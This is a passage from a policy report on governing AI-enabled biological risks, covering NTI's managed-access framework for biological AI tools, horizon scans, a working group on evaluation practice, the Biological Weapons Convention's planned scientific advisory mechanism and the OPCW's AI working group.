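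Carter and colleagues recommended a written framework for managed access, and NTI published one in January 2026. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts tools into four risk levels. It also distinguishes between giving someone the full model, including its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and giving them access through an API, an online connection to a copy the developer controls. The conditions for API access are less strict because the developer can monitor use and keep the safeguards in place.

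| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Trained on very varied genetic or protein data, but not tested in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of one common gene therapy virus that escape existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
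| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and checked against new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

The checks become stricter as the risk increases. At level 2, a developer might confirm an email address and an affiliation. At level 3, it might also hold a video call, or look at identity documents and publications. At level 4, it would verify the project, for example by asking to see a grant or contacting a colleague of the applicant. DNA companies often go further for their riskiest orders, but they ship physical material, whereas an AI tool supplies only information.

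A tool's risk level can also change after its release. Evo 2, one of the two models used to design the phages described earlier, closely resembled the level 2 example until researchers built working viruses from the designs. Carter and Butchello treat laboratory confirmation of new designs as a possible reason to raise a tool's level. But anyone can already download Evo 2, so a higher level would make little practical difference.

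Carter and Butchello acknowledge that tests of legitimacy tend to favour people at rich, established institutions, particularly over those in the Global South. Several interviewees wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person to make the decision instead of an automated check. But all 30 participants they name are listed with organisations based in Europe or the United States, a much narrower group than the forum's membership. This is a weakness in a framework that aims to treat researchers everywhere fairly.

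The report's link to the working group is also uncertain. Carter and Butchello interviewed six developers and funders about existing practice and 15 other people about a first version of the framework, then presented a full draft at an online workshop on 24 September 2025. At least four named forum members took part, but Carter and Butchello say they alone wrote the report, and they do not present it as a product of the working group or the plenary. The report is therefore best cited as expert advice published by NTI, not as the forum's agreed position.

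The framework still needs people to use it. Carter and Butchello suggest that funders offer cheap computing to developers who follow suitable access rules, which would give small laboratories a reason to take part. Some of the organisations they studied had no standard method for assessing risk and no model licence agreements. According to Yassif, NTI's next steps were to work with partners on a platform that would demonstrate managed access and to define the risk levels clearly. Without clear definitions, even careful developers could assign the same tool to different levels.

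### The horizon scans

The October group's call for horizon scanning has the clearest connection to a published product. NTI plans to issue a scan every six months for policymakers, biosecurity researchers and technology developers. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scans*, each scan draws on published work and about 10 to 20 experts, and the working group then acts mainly as a reviewer, commenting on the draft findings and pointing out gaps. Nikki Teran, a consultant who also wrote NTI's account of the 2024 meetings, wrote the first two scans.

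The first scan, *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* (Teran, 2026), appeared in March 2026, about 17 months after the October meeting. It was based on interviews and discussions with 21 experts in late 2025. Teran identified the combination of language models with biological tools as perhaps the most important trend. She also expected automated laboratories to remove points where a trained person might notice dangerous work, but thought a shortage of good data would hold back the biological models.

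The experts disagreed on several points. Some thought that whole-genome models such as Evo were revolutionary, while others found them underwhelming. Some believed that science already had enough data and needed only a smarter system to connect it, while others thought the data too messy and incomplete for that. Teran does not report how many people took each side, so readers can't tell whether the experts were evenly split or only a few disagreed with the majority.

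The scans can pick up developments early. Teran described the experiment with AI-written phage genomes in March 2026, five months before *Science* published it. But a six-monthly report goes out of date quickly. Teran stopped collecting material for the second scan, *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), at the beginning of April 2026, and then had to add a section because Anthropic and OpenAI released major new models that month. Both companies judged that their models could give meaningful help to users with some technical background, though not the expert-level help needed to develop a novel catastrophic weapon.

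The scans describe trends and raise policy questions, but it is hard to trace any decision to them. The most significant policy development in the second scan was a US Senate bill to make DNA screening compulsory. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced it on 4 February 2026, before the first scan appeared, so the scans cannot have prompted it.

In interviews for the second scan, several experts told Teran that the field had concentrated on producing evaluation results without first deciding how much risk is acceptable, a criticism that also applies to the working groups. A government cannot do much with a model's score if nobody has said what score should delay the model's release.

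### Three kinds of test

NTI's description of the newest working group distinguishes three kinds of study that people often call "evaluation" but that answer different questions.

| Kind of study | Question | Example | What it cannot show by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | How well does an AI system perform specified tasks? | The Virology Capabilities Test, a set of expert-level questions | Whether a person could use the answers to cause harm |
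| Safeguard evaluation | Do the controls on a system stop it from giving harmful help? | SecureBio's assessment of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Whether the model would be dangerous without those controls |
| Uplift study | How much better do people perform with AI than without it? | The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues | Whether other people, tasks or models would give the same result |

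Treating one kind of study as another can easily lead to the wrong conclusion. For example, language models score highly on written virology questions, but the laboratory trial found no measurable benefit from AI. These results do not conflict, because the trial also required practical skill. Similarly, a model that refuses every dangerous request may still contain the knowledge needed to answer, which matters if someone bypasses its safeguards.

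A model's poor result can help rule out a capability only if the test could detect that capability and the evaluators tried hard to get the model's best performance. An uplift study also needs enough participants to detect an effect that would matter, and the laboratory trial was weak in this respect.

In the second scan, Teran called uplift studies substantially more informative than standard benchmark tests because they show whether good written answers turn into real ability. But uplift studies are slow, and newer models had replaced the ones used in the laboratory trial by the time its results appeared. Developers will probably continue to rely on capability evaluations for most release decisions, so interpreting them correctly is important.

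None of the three directly measures biological risk. To infer risk from a test result, an analyst needs a threat model, which is an account of who might cause harm, in what setting and by what steps. A high score on a knowledge test means little if a would-be attacker still lacks materials or laboratory skill. Evidence that an AI system can help solve problems during an experiment would be more worrying, provided the help gets someone past a step they could not otherwise complete.

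### The Working Group on Evaluation Practice

NTI and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, launched the AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice through the forum in August 2026. Its members work for organisations that develop or conduct biological capability evaluations in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. NTI says the group complements the older one on horizon scanning and evaluations, and focuses more narrowly on how people design tests and compare their results.

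Test results are hard to compare because they depend on the whole system and the test procedure as well as the model. NTI gives the example of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. If a British evaluator gives a model a virology test with reasoning effort at "high", and a Chinese evaluator gives the same model the same test at "max", they may well get different scores. NTI notes that evaluators do not always report the setting, so a reader could wrongly conclude that one evaluator had made a mistake or that the developer had changed the model.

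Other differences can have the same effect. Evaluators may differ in whether they let the model search the internet or use scientific software, and whether they test it with safety filters on. They may also mark answers differently or compare the model with different groups of people. Full reporting would reveal these differences, but two tests called "virology" could still measure different abilities.

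The group's first line of work addresses this problem. It will use published evaluations to identify what must stay the same for a fair comparison and the minimum that evaluators must report. Where the evidence doesn't support a comparison, the group plans to say so and describe the study that would settle the question.

In its second line of work, the group will connect tested abilities to publicly documented threat models, separating cases in which AI helps an inexperienced person from those in which it extends what an expert can do. In the third, members will examine whether the tests measure what they are supposed to, whether repeated runs give similar scores, and whether the questions appeared in the models' training data or have become too easy for the models. In the fourth, members will specify what further evidence a developer or government needs before using a result to change safeguards,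 restrict access or release a model.

NTI expects four initial products:

- a research agenda, which may suggest who is best placed to do each piece of work
- a taxonomy, or classification, of evaluations that builds on one from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers
- a template for reporting what evaluators tested, how they tested it and how uncertain the results are
- an exercise in which members decide what to do about the same hypothetical or published finding

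The template is likely to be the easiest for others to adopt. It will add to existing general guidance from a network of government institutes. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes that guidance. The exercise may be the most revealing, because if two organisations respond differently to the same finding, the group will try to establish whether they read the evidence differently, imagined different threats or had different thresholds for action. Showing where the thresholds differ would help with the complaint in the second horizon scan, but the group does not plan to set a common threshold.

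The group will not evaluate or certify individual models, audit or endorse a company's safety framework, or decide for any member whether to release a model. It also will not design biological experiments or give practical help with biological production. Developers therefore cannot advertise a model as approved by the group, and governments cannot rely on it to identify dangerous models.

### What the group gives up in order to meet

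Members join by invitation, and NTI does not publish the list of members. Meetings follow the Chatham House Rule. The strictest rule is that members may discuss only information that is already lawfully public and must keep their analysis of methods general. They may not share exact prompts, ways around safeguards, unpublished test questions or laboratory instructions.

These limits let rival companies send staff without exposing trade secrets, and let specialists criticise a method without seeming to speak for an employer or a country. The rule on public information probably also reduces legal risk. In the first scan, Teran reported growing concern that export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries, might cover model evaluations. If a lawyer had to approve every slide, a meeting between Chinese and American evaluators would be much harder to arrange.

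Outsiders cannot judge the group's balance because its membership list is unpublished. They know the four jurisdictions, but not how many members China has or whether most members work for AI developers, governments or independent evaluators. The balance matters because each of these employers has an interest in the outcome. A developer may prefer a short reporting template, while an organisation that sells evaluations may benefit if its own methods become the norm.

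SecureBio, an American organisation that gives the group technical advice, shows how these interests can overlap. It tests models for biological risks before release, and the European Commission's AI Office has chosen it to develop biological evaluations for enforcing the AI Act. SecureBio (2026) describes this as its second major government contract of the kind, after one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. This work makes it a well-informed adviser but also gives it a stake in which methods the group recommends. NTI could ease the problem without naming members by publishing how many come from each jurisdiction and type of organisation.

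Countries without major evaluators have no evident place in the new group, although they were among those NTI most wanted to involve when it founded the forum. Under the 2024 rules, they would have a say when results reach the plenary. NTI promises to publish the new group's findings and reporting conventions, but does not describe a plenary discussion before publication.

Excluding unpublished evidence may be the greater drawback. Developers often test models before release and without filters, but do not publish everything they find. If a company's report omits the reasoning effort used in a test, its own employee cannot supply that setting at a meeting. The group can recommend that future reports include it, so the rule does little harm to the reporting template. The rule does much more harm to the work on test quality, because evaluators often keep their questions secret to stop models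 from learning the answers, and members cannot check whether a secret question is good. They can suggest a study for each organisation to run separately, then discuss whatever the organisations choose to publish.

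## The planned scientific advisory mechanism of the Biological Weapons Convention

More than 180 countries have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, and each has an equal say in running it, whereas the AIxBio Global Forum and its working groups choose whom to invite. Since 2023 these countries have been negotiating a permanent scientific advisory mechanism to which each could send an expert. At the start of December 2026 the mechanism existed only as a draft, and the negotiators had one week of scheduled talks left.

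### A broad ban without a scientific body

The convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. Its states parties promise not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The ban has no fixed list of agents and covers any biological agent or toxin, unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, such as making a vaccine, and in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Specialists call this the general purpose criterion. In CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports on the talks, the analyst Richard Guthrie notes that the ban therefore extends to undiscovered pathogens. It would also apply to a virus designed by an AI model.

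The ban still applies as science advances, but states parties need up-to-date knowledge of what science has made possible to decide what to guard against. They have no standing scientific body to advise them. They meet once a year and hold a larger Review Conference every five years. Article XII of the treaty requires the review to take new science and technology into account. According to the International Science Council (2025), states parties have relied on ad hoc expert panels and occasional submissions from national delegations. Countries with strong laboratories can brief their own diplomats, but many countries cannot. The council wants a mechanism that informs all states parties, whatever their scientific resources.

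The August 2026 session included a good example of ad hoc advice. The programme from UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, listed a briefing at which staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory would tell diplomats what current AI systems can and cannot do in biology. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank, organised the 45-minute briefing, which was scheduled before the day's negotiations. Such briefings can be very useful, but the speakers do not have to agree on a written finding, developers decide what to reveal about their own products, and nobody is obliged to hold another briefing the following year.

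The 2022 Review Conference decided to develop a more permanent scientific advisory mechanism and set up a temporary Working Group, open to all states parties, to recommend how the mechanism should work. The conference also gave the group six other subjects, including verification, which means checking that countries obey the treaty. Verification had been deadlocked since 2001, when negotiations on a legally binding addition to the treaty stopped.

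The conference also asked for a mechanism to help countries obtain equipment, training and knowledge for peaceful biology under Article X of the treaty. Some delegates think the two mechanisms should have equal prominence, so the negotiators have drafted them in parallel and expect to adopt them together. An argument about trade restrictions can therefore delay the scientific advisory mechanism, which would advise on AI.

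### The planned design

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (1 October 2025) sets out the scientific mechanism in an annex. Delegations have since revised parts of it, and the table includes the main changes raised in the 2026 talks.

| Body | Members | Who chooses them | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review Group | One expert from each state party that wants to take part | Each state party | Meets for four days a year and writes a broad review of the assigned topics |
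| Reporting Committee | Up to 25 experts | The Review Conference, from candidates whom states parties nominate | Meets twice a year for three days and writes a report with findings and recommendations |
| Bureau | A chairperson and two vice-chairpersons | The annual meeting of states parties in the 2025 draft, the Review Group in the text of August 2026 | Leads the mechanism and presides over its meetings |
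| Temporary working groups | Up to 15 specialists each, including outsiders | The group's chairperson proposes names, and states parties may object | Study one narrow question for a limited time |

The Review Group is meant to include everyone, while the Reporting Committee is small enough to draft a report. Members of both would serve in a personal capacity, so a Brazilian expert would not speak for Brazil. In the parallel mechanism on cooperation, by contrast, government representatives would make up the smaller body, CBW Events reported in August 2025. A government would still have to nominate each scientist, however, and a government that dislikes independent advice could nominate someone unlikely to give it.

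Under the 2025 draft, any state party may nominate one or more candidates for the Reporting Committee. The Review Conference then consults states parties and appoints members, aiming for a good range of expertise, fair regional distribution and gender balance. Candidates must be citizens of states parties and should be eminent people from research institutes, universities, biological companies or defence organisations, preferably ones who already know the treaty. The list of backgrounds does not mention AI developers, and few of them are likely to know much about a disarmament treaty, so the committee could easily have many microbiologists but very few members who have trained an AI model.

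In February 2026 delegations settled on "up to" 25 members and reacted well to a new way of choosing them. The mechanism's chairperson would compile a list from the nominations, in consultation with states parties, and the conference would adopt the list as a package. This should reduce bargaining over individual seats. However, Guthrie pointed out that the chairperson would have to start work before the conference that creates the mechanism. The first round will probably need a special arrangement.

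Members of the standing bodies would generally serve three years and could serve one more term. To avoid replacing everyone at once, the first members would draw lots for terms of two or three years. Terms this short do not suit the Reporting Committee, because the conference that appoints it meets only every five years. One paragraph of the 2025 draft leaves the length of the committee's terms blank, which suggests that the negotiators had not solved the problem. In August 2026 they agreed that states parties could meet informally to fill unexpected vacancies, which saves the cost of a formal meeting.

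States parties would pay for the mechanism mainly through their regular contributions to the treaty's budget. These would cover the meetings, three new staff in the treaty's small secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, and the participation costs of Reporting Committee members. The 2025 draft did not commit to covering these costs for Review Group members, but it did allow them to attend online. In August 2026 delegations agreed that both bodies would hold their formal meetings in person in Geneva, and that only the committee could also meet online, informally. Unless someone pays for travel, the countries that most need the advice may find it hardest to send an expert. A sponsorship programme brought experts from 33 developing countries to the August talks, and a similar programme could help Review Group members attend.

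Both bodies would meet in private, and observers could attend only under set conditions. This gives limited protection against information hazards, because a full Review Group would have more than 180 experts and the secretariat could post the findings online. Members would be wise to treat anything they tell the Review Group as if it were public.

### How an AI question would pass through it

Suppose the mechanism had already been running in August 2026, when *Science* published the experiment with AI-written phage genomes, and a government wanted to know whether such models call for new measures under the treaty. Under the October 2025 draft, the question would go through these steps:

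1. The Review Conference would already have chosen broad themes by consensus. If one of them covered AI and biology, the annual meeting of states parties in December 2026 could assign this specific question.
2. The Review Group would meet within 90 days, so by about March 2027. It would have four days to write a broad review and adopt it by consensus. The review could include minority views, so it could record scientists' disagreement over how much the experiment matters.
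3. The Reporting Committee would take up the review at its two meetings later in 2027. It would then adopt its own report, with findings and recommendations.
4. If the committee needed more specialised knowledge, it could recommend a temporary working group on, for example, how to test genome models. The group would need money and the approval of states parties through a silence procedure, under which a proposal passes unless somebody objects before a deadline.
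5. The states parties would receive the report at their meeting in December 2027 and decide what to do, if anything. The mechanism would have no authority over policy.

The answer would arrive about 16 months after the experiment, even if nothing went wrong. That is slow for a field in which even NTI's six-monthly horizon scans go out of date quickly. The mechanism would be better suited to questions that stay relevant for longer, such as whether states should require safeguards on biodesign tools at all, than to judging a particular model.

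Step 4 is probably the main way for people who build AI systems to take part. A temporary group may include experts from outside the mechanism, and its chairperson may invite others from industry and universities to contribute. In February 2026 delegations agreed that a group could meet at less than 60 days' notice if its members were willing. However, a single government could prevent the group from forming by objecting.

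In 2024, experts from five regions met in Trieste, Italy, to simulate the mechanism, with AI as their subject. They made no recommendations, so the exercise did not test the hardest task, agreeing on advice that some governments will not want to hear. A simulation also cannot show whom governments would nominate once the findings mattered to them.

The mechanism would have some existing work to draw on. On 20 and 21 August 2026, during the negotiations, the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the Implementation Support Unit held two public discussions (summarised in UNIDIR 2026). One covered practical tools, including RAND's graded scale for the risks of AI-enabled biological tools, which is intended to identify dangerous ones early without restricting all the others. Researchers in Hamburg are training an AI model to detect changes in the "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain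 in a factory, which could mean that someone has substituted a strain that makes a harmful agent. The Hamburg project is at an early stage, but it gives a scientific body reason to study how AI could support the treaty, as well as the risks AI poses.

The other discussion dealt with the design of the mechanism. Speakers recommended short, accessible briefs for diplomats, arguing that scientific advice has little effect until someone translates it. Guthrie argues that diplomats could make the advice less useful if they specify too closely what each report must contain. Scientists may know something relevant that the people asking the question don't, and a report that answers only the exact question may leave it out.

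### The negotiations of August 2026

The Working Group held its ninth and second-to-last session in Geneva from 17 to 21 August. Its chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, opened by citing recent reports that AI had designed viruses unknown in nature. According to the United Nations transcript, he warned of a gap between what the technology can do and states' ability to understand and govern it, and said that closing this gap was why the group's work mattered.

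The group then went through the draft paragraph by paragraph. The draft used green for text that delegations had agreed in a formal session and yellow for text agreed only in informal talks. Meyer wanted delegations to agree the yellow text formally and quickly, and told them that he had heard their national positions often enough. The UN's transcripts come from speech recognition software and are not official records, so they are more reliable for each country's position than for its exact words.

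#### Regional and gender balance

The draft had several competing phrases in brackets on who should sit on the mechanism's bodies. In the United Nations transcript for the afternoon of 18 August, *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, Niger asked for membership "reflecting equitable geographical representation". Its delegate explained that Niger wanted the change because the existing wording, "with due reflection of", required only an effort and not a result. South Africa, Panama, Algeria, Thailand, Cuba and Spain supported both this change and a reference to gender balance.

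Iran supported Niger on geography but preferred wording about equal opportunities for men and women to participate. Russia also preferred that wording and could accept the older wording on geography. China supported fair regional representation and could accept either phrase on gender. The United States opposed all the bracketed language and did not explain why. When Meyer asked whether it could join a consensus, its delegate replied that "regrettably" it could not.

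Pakistan, which was leading a small group on the science text, offered a compromise on the last day, but the paragraph under discussion remained unresolved. Spain thought the compromise diluted the reference to gender balance, which Spain already regarded as a concession. Panama argued that Latin America, Africa and Europe have different vulnerabilities. Uganda's delegate said that his country has many outbreaks and that he would be shocked if people discussed such matters without countries like his.

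Uganda's argument is strong where AI is concerned. Most leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so a committee chosen only for technical distinction could easily consist of people from a few countries. Experts who have managed epidemics also know things that model developers do not, such as how long an unusual outbreak can go unnoticed. The exact phrase may matter less than it seems, because if the Review Conference appoints the committee by consensus, any state whose region is missing can block the list.

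#### Undeclared conflicts of interest

The negotiators also disagreed about whether experts should be required to declare conflicts of interest. The draft asked members of the Reporting Committee and the temporary groups to submit a statement about any activity that could affect their impartiality, or appear to. Meyer, who said that Brazilian ambassadors have to make such declarations, asked what would happen if an expert lied. The group could punish the expert, the government that had nominated the expert, or nobody.

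Russia saw no need for the paragraph. It argued that the nominating government is responsible for its choice, that Russia has no such practice at home, and that someone could use groundless accusations to stop an expert from working. Cuba said that nobody could check the declarations and that other paragraphs already protected the experts' independence. India feared that declarations could be misused for political purposes, and suggested encouraging members to make them voluntarily and in good faith.

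Canada replied that scientists routinely make these declarations and that their purpose is openness, not punishment. The United States agreed, adding that the most experienced people often have conflicts of interest, which governments can take into account if they know about them. France wanted declarations before appointment, so that states could reconsider their choice, and Peru wanted them to continue throughout a member's term. Panama could accept both ideas but thought that a voluntary system might undermine the mechanism. Britain suggested that the chair of the relevant body could review the membership of anyone who submitted a false or incomplete declaration. Poland's delegate said that the chemical weapons treaty's advisory board has a similar rule and reported never having seen a government abuse it.

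Germany, Australia and Italy thought declarations were worth having even without a formal penalty, because they build trust. Germany also said that earlier drafts had dealt with the consequences, but that delegations had since deleted those provisions. The October 2025 draft, for example, would have allowed the bureau to suspend or dismiss a member who broke the code of conduct.

This rule would matter a good deal for AI because many of the people who understand the models best work for the companies that make them, hold shares in those companies or test the models under contract. Barring them all would leave the committee poorly informed, but if they serve without declaring their interests, readers of its report cannot tell whose interests may have shaped a finding. Russia's worry about malicious accusations is reasonable, but a rule that applies to everyone before appointment, as France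 proposed, would leave less room for such accusations than raising conflicts of interest case by case later.

#### Annual reports

On 18 August the draft contained a phrase that would have sent the committee's annual reports to the Review Conference, which meets every five years. Several delegations had missed it when Meyer declared the paragraph agreed. Britain objected that holding the reports until the Review Conference would seriously undermine advice on emerging science. Korea, France, Germany, Panama, Singapore and Spain also wanted governments to hear from the scientists more often, and the United States proposed an annual report to the meeting of states parties.

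Russia pointed out that Article XII assigns the review of new science to the Review Conference, and it opposed giving the annual meeting a new role. Cuba also objected to mentioning the annual meeting. Iran wanted the committee's work to go through the Review Group, where every country can have an expert. Niger suggested annual reports plus a consolidated report before each Review Conference.

The next day Pakistan's small group found a solution similar to Niger's. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the Review Group will report to states parties every year, and the Review Conference will receive a compilation covering five years. Under the text, the committee will also report through the Review Group. This was the most important agreement of the week for AI, because an assessment of AI models would be nearly worthless after five years.

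The compromise could still delay reports. When Iran first suggested sending reports through the Review Group, Germany warned that the order of meetings might make this impractical. Under the October 2025 draft, the Review Group meets early in the year and the committee meets afterwards, so a finished report might have to wait for the Review Group's next meeting. States could avoid this by changing the calendar or letting the Review Group approve the report in writing.

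#### Consensus

Meyer had set aside the two subjects he considered most contentious, decision-making by consensus and the powers of the annual meeting, so the words "by consensus" stayed in brackets in many paragraphs.

Some delegations want the mechanism's experts to adopt their reports by consensus, though many of these delegations accept that a report could set out differing opinions. UNIDIR's speakers said that openly recording dissent is legitimate and often more useful than forced agreement. That seems right for AI, where good scientists reach different conclusions from the same experiment. If every expert had to accept every sentence, a report would probably contain little that governments did not already know.

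The mechanism can get topics, members and working groups only if governments agree by consensus. Supporters of the consensus rule see it as the foundation of cooperation between states, because it prevents a majority from imposing decisions on the rest. Critics note that it gives each state a veto. CBW Events reported a similar division over the annual meeting in February, with some delegations wanting only the Review Conference to take decisions and others wanting the annual meeting to keep the treaty up to date. The second approach has a precedent. When the 2016 Review Conference could not agree on a programme of work, it passed the task to the next annual meeting, which adopted one. If the annual meeting could not step in this way, one failed decision at a Review Conference could leave the mechanism idle for five years.

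At the August session, the need for consensus allowed a dispute about verification to delay agreement on the scientific mechanism. On the first day, the United States asked to hold back a verification paragraph that delegations had provisionally accepted in informal talks, because it had concerns about legally binding measures. Russia then declined to confirm several passages on the scientific mechanism, including one on reserve experts, until the verification paragraph was agreed. It argued that if other delegations could leave provisionally accepted text unconfirmed, so could Russia. By the end of the week, the small groups had settled most of the verification text and much of the science text.

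#### The Tianjin guidelines

Even voluntary measures can be difficult to agree on. In the October 2025 draft, states parties would "welcome" the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a set of non-binding principles for scientists' codes of conduct, as one useful model among several, but the verb "welcome" was disputed.

By August the sentence on the guidelines used the verb "acknowledge". The United States proposed deleting the sentence, and Iran suggested that states "take note" of the guidelines instead. China recalled that an earlier version had used "endorse" and said it could go no further than "acknowledge". Russia indicated that it disagreed with the United States. Any scientist or institution can use the guidelines whatever wording states choose, so the choice has little practical effect. But if the mechanism later recommends a code of conduct for people who build biodesign tools, governments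 may judge the code partly by which country it came from.

### How much has been agreed

The share of agreed text rose from about half in December 2025, according to CBW Events, to 75% in February 2026, counting both yellow and green text. At the end of the August session, the secretariat put the share at 93.5% on the same basis.

These percentages make an agreement look closer than it is. They measure the amount of text, so a paragraph on meeting dates can count as much as one on who holds a veto, and the remaining 6.5% includes the subjects Meyer set aside as the hardest. States can also withdraw their agreement to any green text until they have accepted the whole report. Meyer said on 20 August that he had no doubt delegations would reopen green text in December (United Nations transcript, 2026).

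The Working Group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA. At the time of writing, it was not clear whether the informal talks since August had settled the remaining disputes. States parties will then hold their annual meeting from 14 to 16 December, where they will set the dates of the 2027 Review Conference.

The Review Conference would still have to adopt any plan agreed in December before the mechanism could be created. Meyer has warned that without temporary arrangements, the new bodies might then be unable to start until the following conference, in 2032. Even with such arrangements, a first report before 2028 looks unlikely.

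### Universal membership and the cost in time

The main argument for including every country is that the treaty binds all of them. If 25 scientists from a few rich countries warned that AI had made some kind of weapon easier to build, other governments could suspect a plan to restrict their access to technology. They would find the warning harder to dismiss if their own experts had helped review the evidence. The Review Group would also give diplomats from small countries a colleague at home who had studied the subject, which no invitation-only forum can do for as many countries.

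The negotiations have taken a lot of time. The Working Group first met on 15 March 2023, one day after OpenAI released GPT-4. States gave it 60 days of substantive talks over four years and urged it to finish before the end of 2025. It missed that date and will have used all 60 days by 11 December. Some of the time went on very small points. On 18 August delegations had a long exchange about an old request for reports "biannually", which in English can mean either twice a year or every two years. The text in the other five official languages had never been ambiguous, and the secretariat confirmed that the few countries that report had always done so every other year. Russia and India still wanted the new text to repeat the old wording, and one delegation after another proposed ways around the problem, according to the United Nations transcript.

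States also cannot all take part equally in universal talks. To save time in August, Meyer divided the work among small groups that met simultaneously. Delegations with only one person available could not follow them all, and even Australia said it had been unable to attend every group. Diplomats also change posts, and Guthrie estimated in February that perhaps only a handful of those present had been through the training on scientific advice held before the 2022 conference.

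The delays stem from the consensus rule as well as from universal membership. Guthrie reports that the vast majority of delegations broadly support the package, and names Iran and Russia as the two that had raised objections in recent sessions. In August the United States also stood alone or nearly alone on several points, including regional balance and whether donors other than states parties could help to fund cooperation projects. Because the group works by consensus, each of the three could hold up the text. A universal body that could vote on routine matters, such as starting a working group, would avoid much of the delay while keeping most of the legitimacy that universal membership brings. But the states that value their veto would have to agree to give it up, and there is no sign that they will.

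Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 Review Conference, gave the clearest warning about failure in his farewell speech on 21 August. He was optimistic about a deal in December, but said that without one "the whole process risks imploding". He said states would return to their position in 2021, before they had agreed to negotiate, because they would not repeat the effort. Bencini helped to create the process and had an interest in urging delegations to compromise. Still, Guthrie reaches a similar conclusion, and doubts that many states would pay for another four years of talks after a failure.

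Some delegates have privately begun to wonder about using another forum. Guthrie considers the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons, an obvious choice. Scientific advice could support investigations of alleged attacks under the protocol. The protocol also has no equivalent of Article X, so states would not have to balance two mechanisms against each other. That would remove one obstacle, but also the main thing that many developing countries hope to gain from the present deal. They would therefore have less reason to support a scientific body there and would give less weight to its advice on AI.

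## Expert panels whose members serve as individuals

The Biological Weapons Convention still has no scientific body, but governments already take advice from several international panels whose members speak only for themselves. Three of them cover part of AI-enabled biological risk: the advisory board of the chemical weapons treaty, a World Health Organization (WHO) group that specialises in biology, and the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI.

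### The chemical weapons treaty's board

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. It has inspectors and a permanent Scientific Advisory Board. The board is a working example of how individual scientists can advise the members of a treaty, and it served as a model for the planned biological mechanism. Its subject is chemistry, so it is not suited to assessing whether AI could help someone design a virus.

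Under the treaty, the OPCW's Director-General appoints the board's members for their expertise, after consulting states parties. The 25 members serve in a personal capacity for rotating terms. UNIDIR describes the balance between regions and between men and women as informal. This informality avoids the arguments over wording that have occupied the biological negotiators, but it leaves a region with few members no rule to appeal to.

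The board's advice reaches governments along with the Director-General's comments. At its 2024 session, the board heard seven briefings from outside speakers on subjects including machine learning and laboratory automation (OPCW, 2024). It finished its report on 31 May. The Director-General issued comments on 4 July in OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Thirty-Eighth Session* (2024), in time for the next week's meeting of the Executive Council, a smaller body of elected member states.

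Before each five-yearly Review Conference, the Director-General also asks the board for a broader report on new science. In 2023 that report and the reply to it, OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2023), were both dated 22 February, almost three months before the conference opened. Governments therefore get the scientists' findings and the organisation's view of them as separate documents, and do not have to act on either.

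The board's advice on AI has so far led mostly to more study. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the steps. The board recommended in 2018 that the OPCW keep assessing AI, held a two-day workshop in 2022, and recommended close monitoring of AI-assisted chemistry in 2023. The Director-General met ten outside experts in April 2024, and AiXist Consortium (2025), a non-governmental group, names IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture among the participants. A full working group on AI started in January 2025.

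### The working group on AI

After consulting the board, the Director-General may set up temporary working groups that can include outsiders. Under the draft for the biological mechanism, however, one government's objection could stop such a group from forming.

The AI group had 15 members from 14 countries. Some sat on the board, and the rest came from universities and the technology and chemical industries. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum, a board member, chaired the group. It had one year, 2025, to answer written questions about six technical areas, from planning the synthesis of chemicals to training inspectors. It divided the work among four subgroups, whose leaders came from Australia, South Korea, South Africa and Austria (OPCW, 2026).

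The full group met in person twice in The Hague and once in Shanghai, with regular online meetings in between. It heard 26 presentations: 13 from invited experts, ten from its own members and three from OPCW staff, who explained what the organisation needed. The group's work is one of the few activities on AI and weapons supported by the European Union and the United States, which paid for it, and by China, which hosted the Shanghai meeting.

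The subgroups prepared findings in their own areas, and the whole group then agreed on them by consensus. The OPCW published the report in March 2026, 20 months after the Director-General had announced the group. Governments did not negotiate the group's membership or the report's text, so political delay cannot explain most of that time, and careful advice from part-time experts is slow even without such delay.

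The group found that AI tools can now suggest ways to make a chemical, which reduces the time and expertise needed to plan a synthesis. This helps legitimate chemists but could also help someone seeking a weapon. The group also saw many uses for AI within the OPCW, such as checking countries' declarations of their chemical activities.

Fifteen of the group's 16 recommendations are for the OPCW alone. They include hiring data scientists and keeping a list of companies whose synthesis-planning tools are open to the public without identity checks. Another is to draw up warning signs of AI misuse, such as unusual patterns of queries, that national authorities could look for. The remaining recommendation, which is also addressed to states parties, is for countries with advanced AI to form partnerships with countries that are just starting to use it.

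The first recommendation, to keep monitoring AI, is close to the board's advice in 2018 and 2023. Most of the others are specific enough for states to check later whether the OPCW has carried them out. The group also wants OPCW staff to consider using AI to look for unfamiliar ways of making known chemical warfare agents, so that the organisation can prepare for them. This would create an information hazard, because the results would be useful to an attacker, and the recommendation contains no rules for protecting them.

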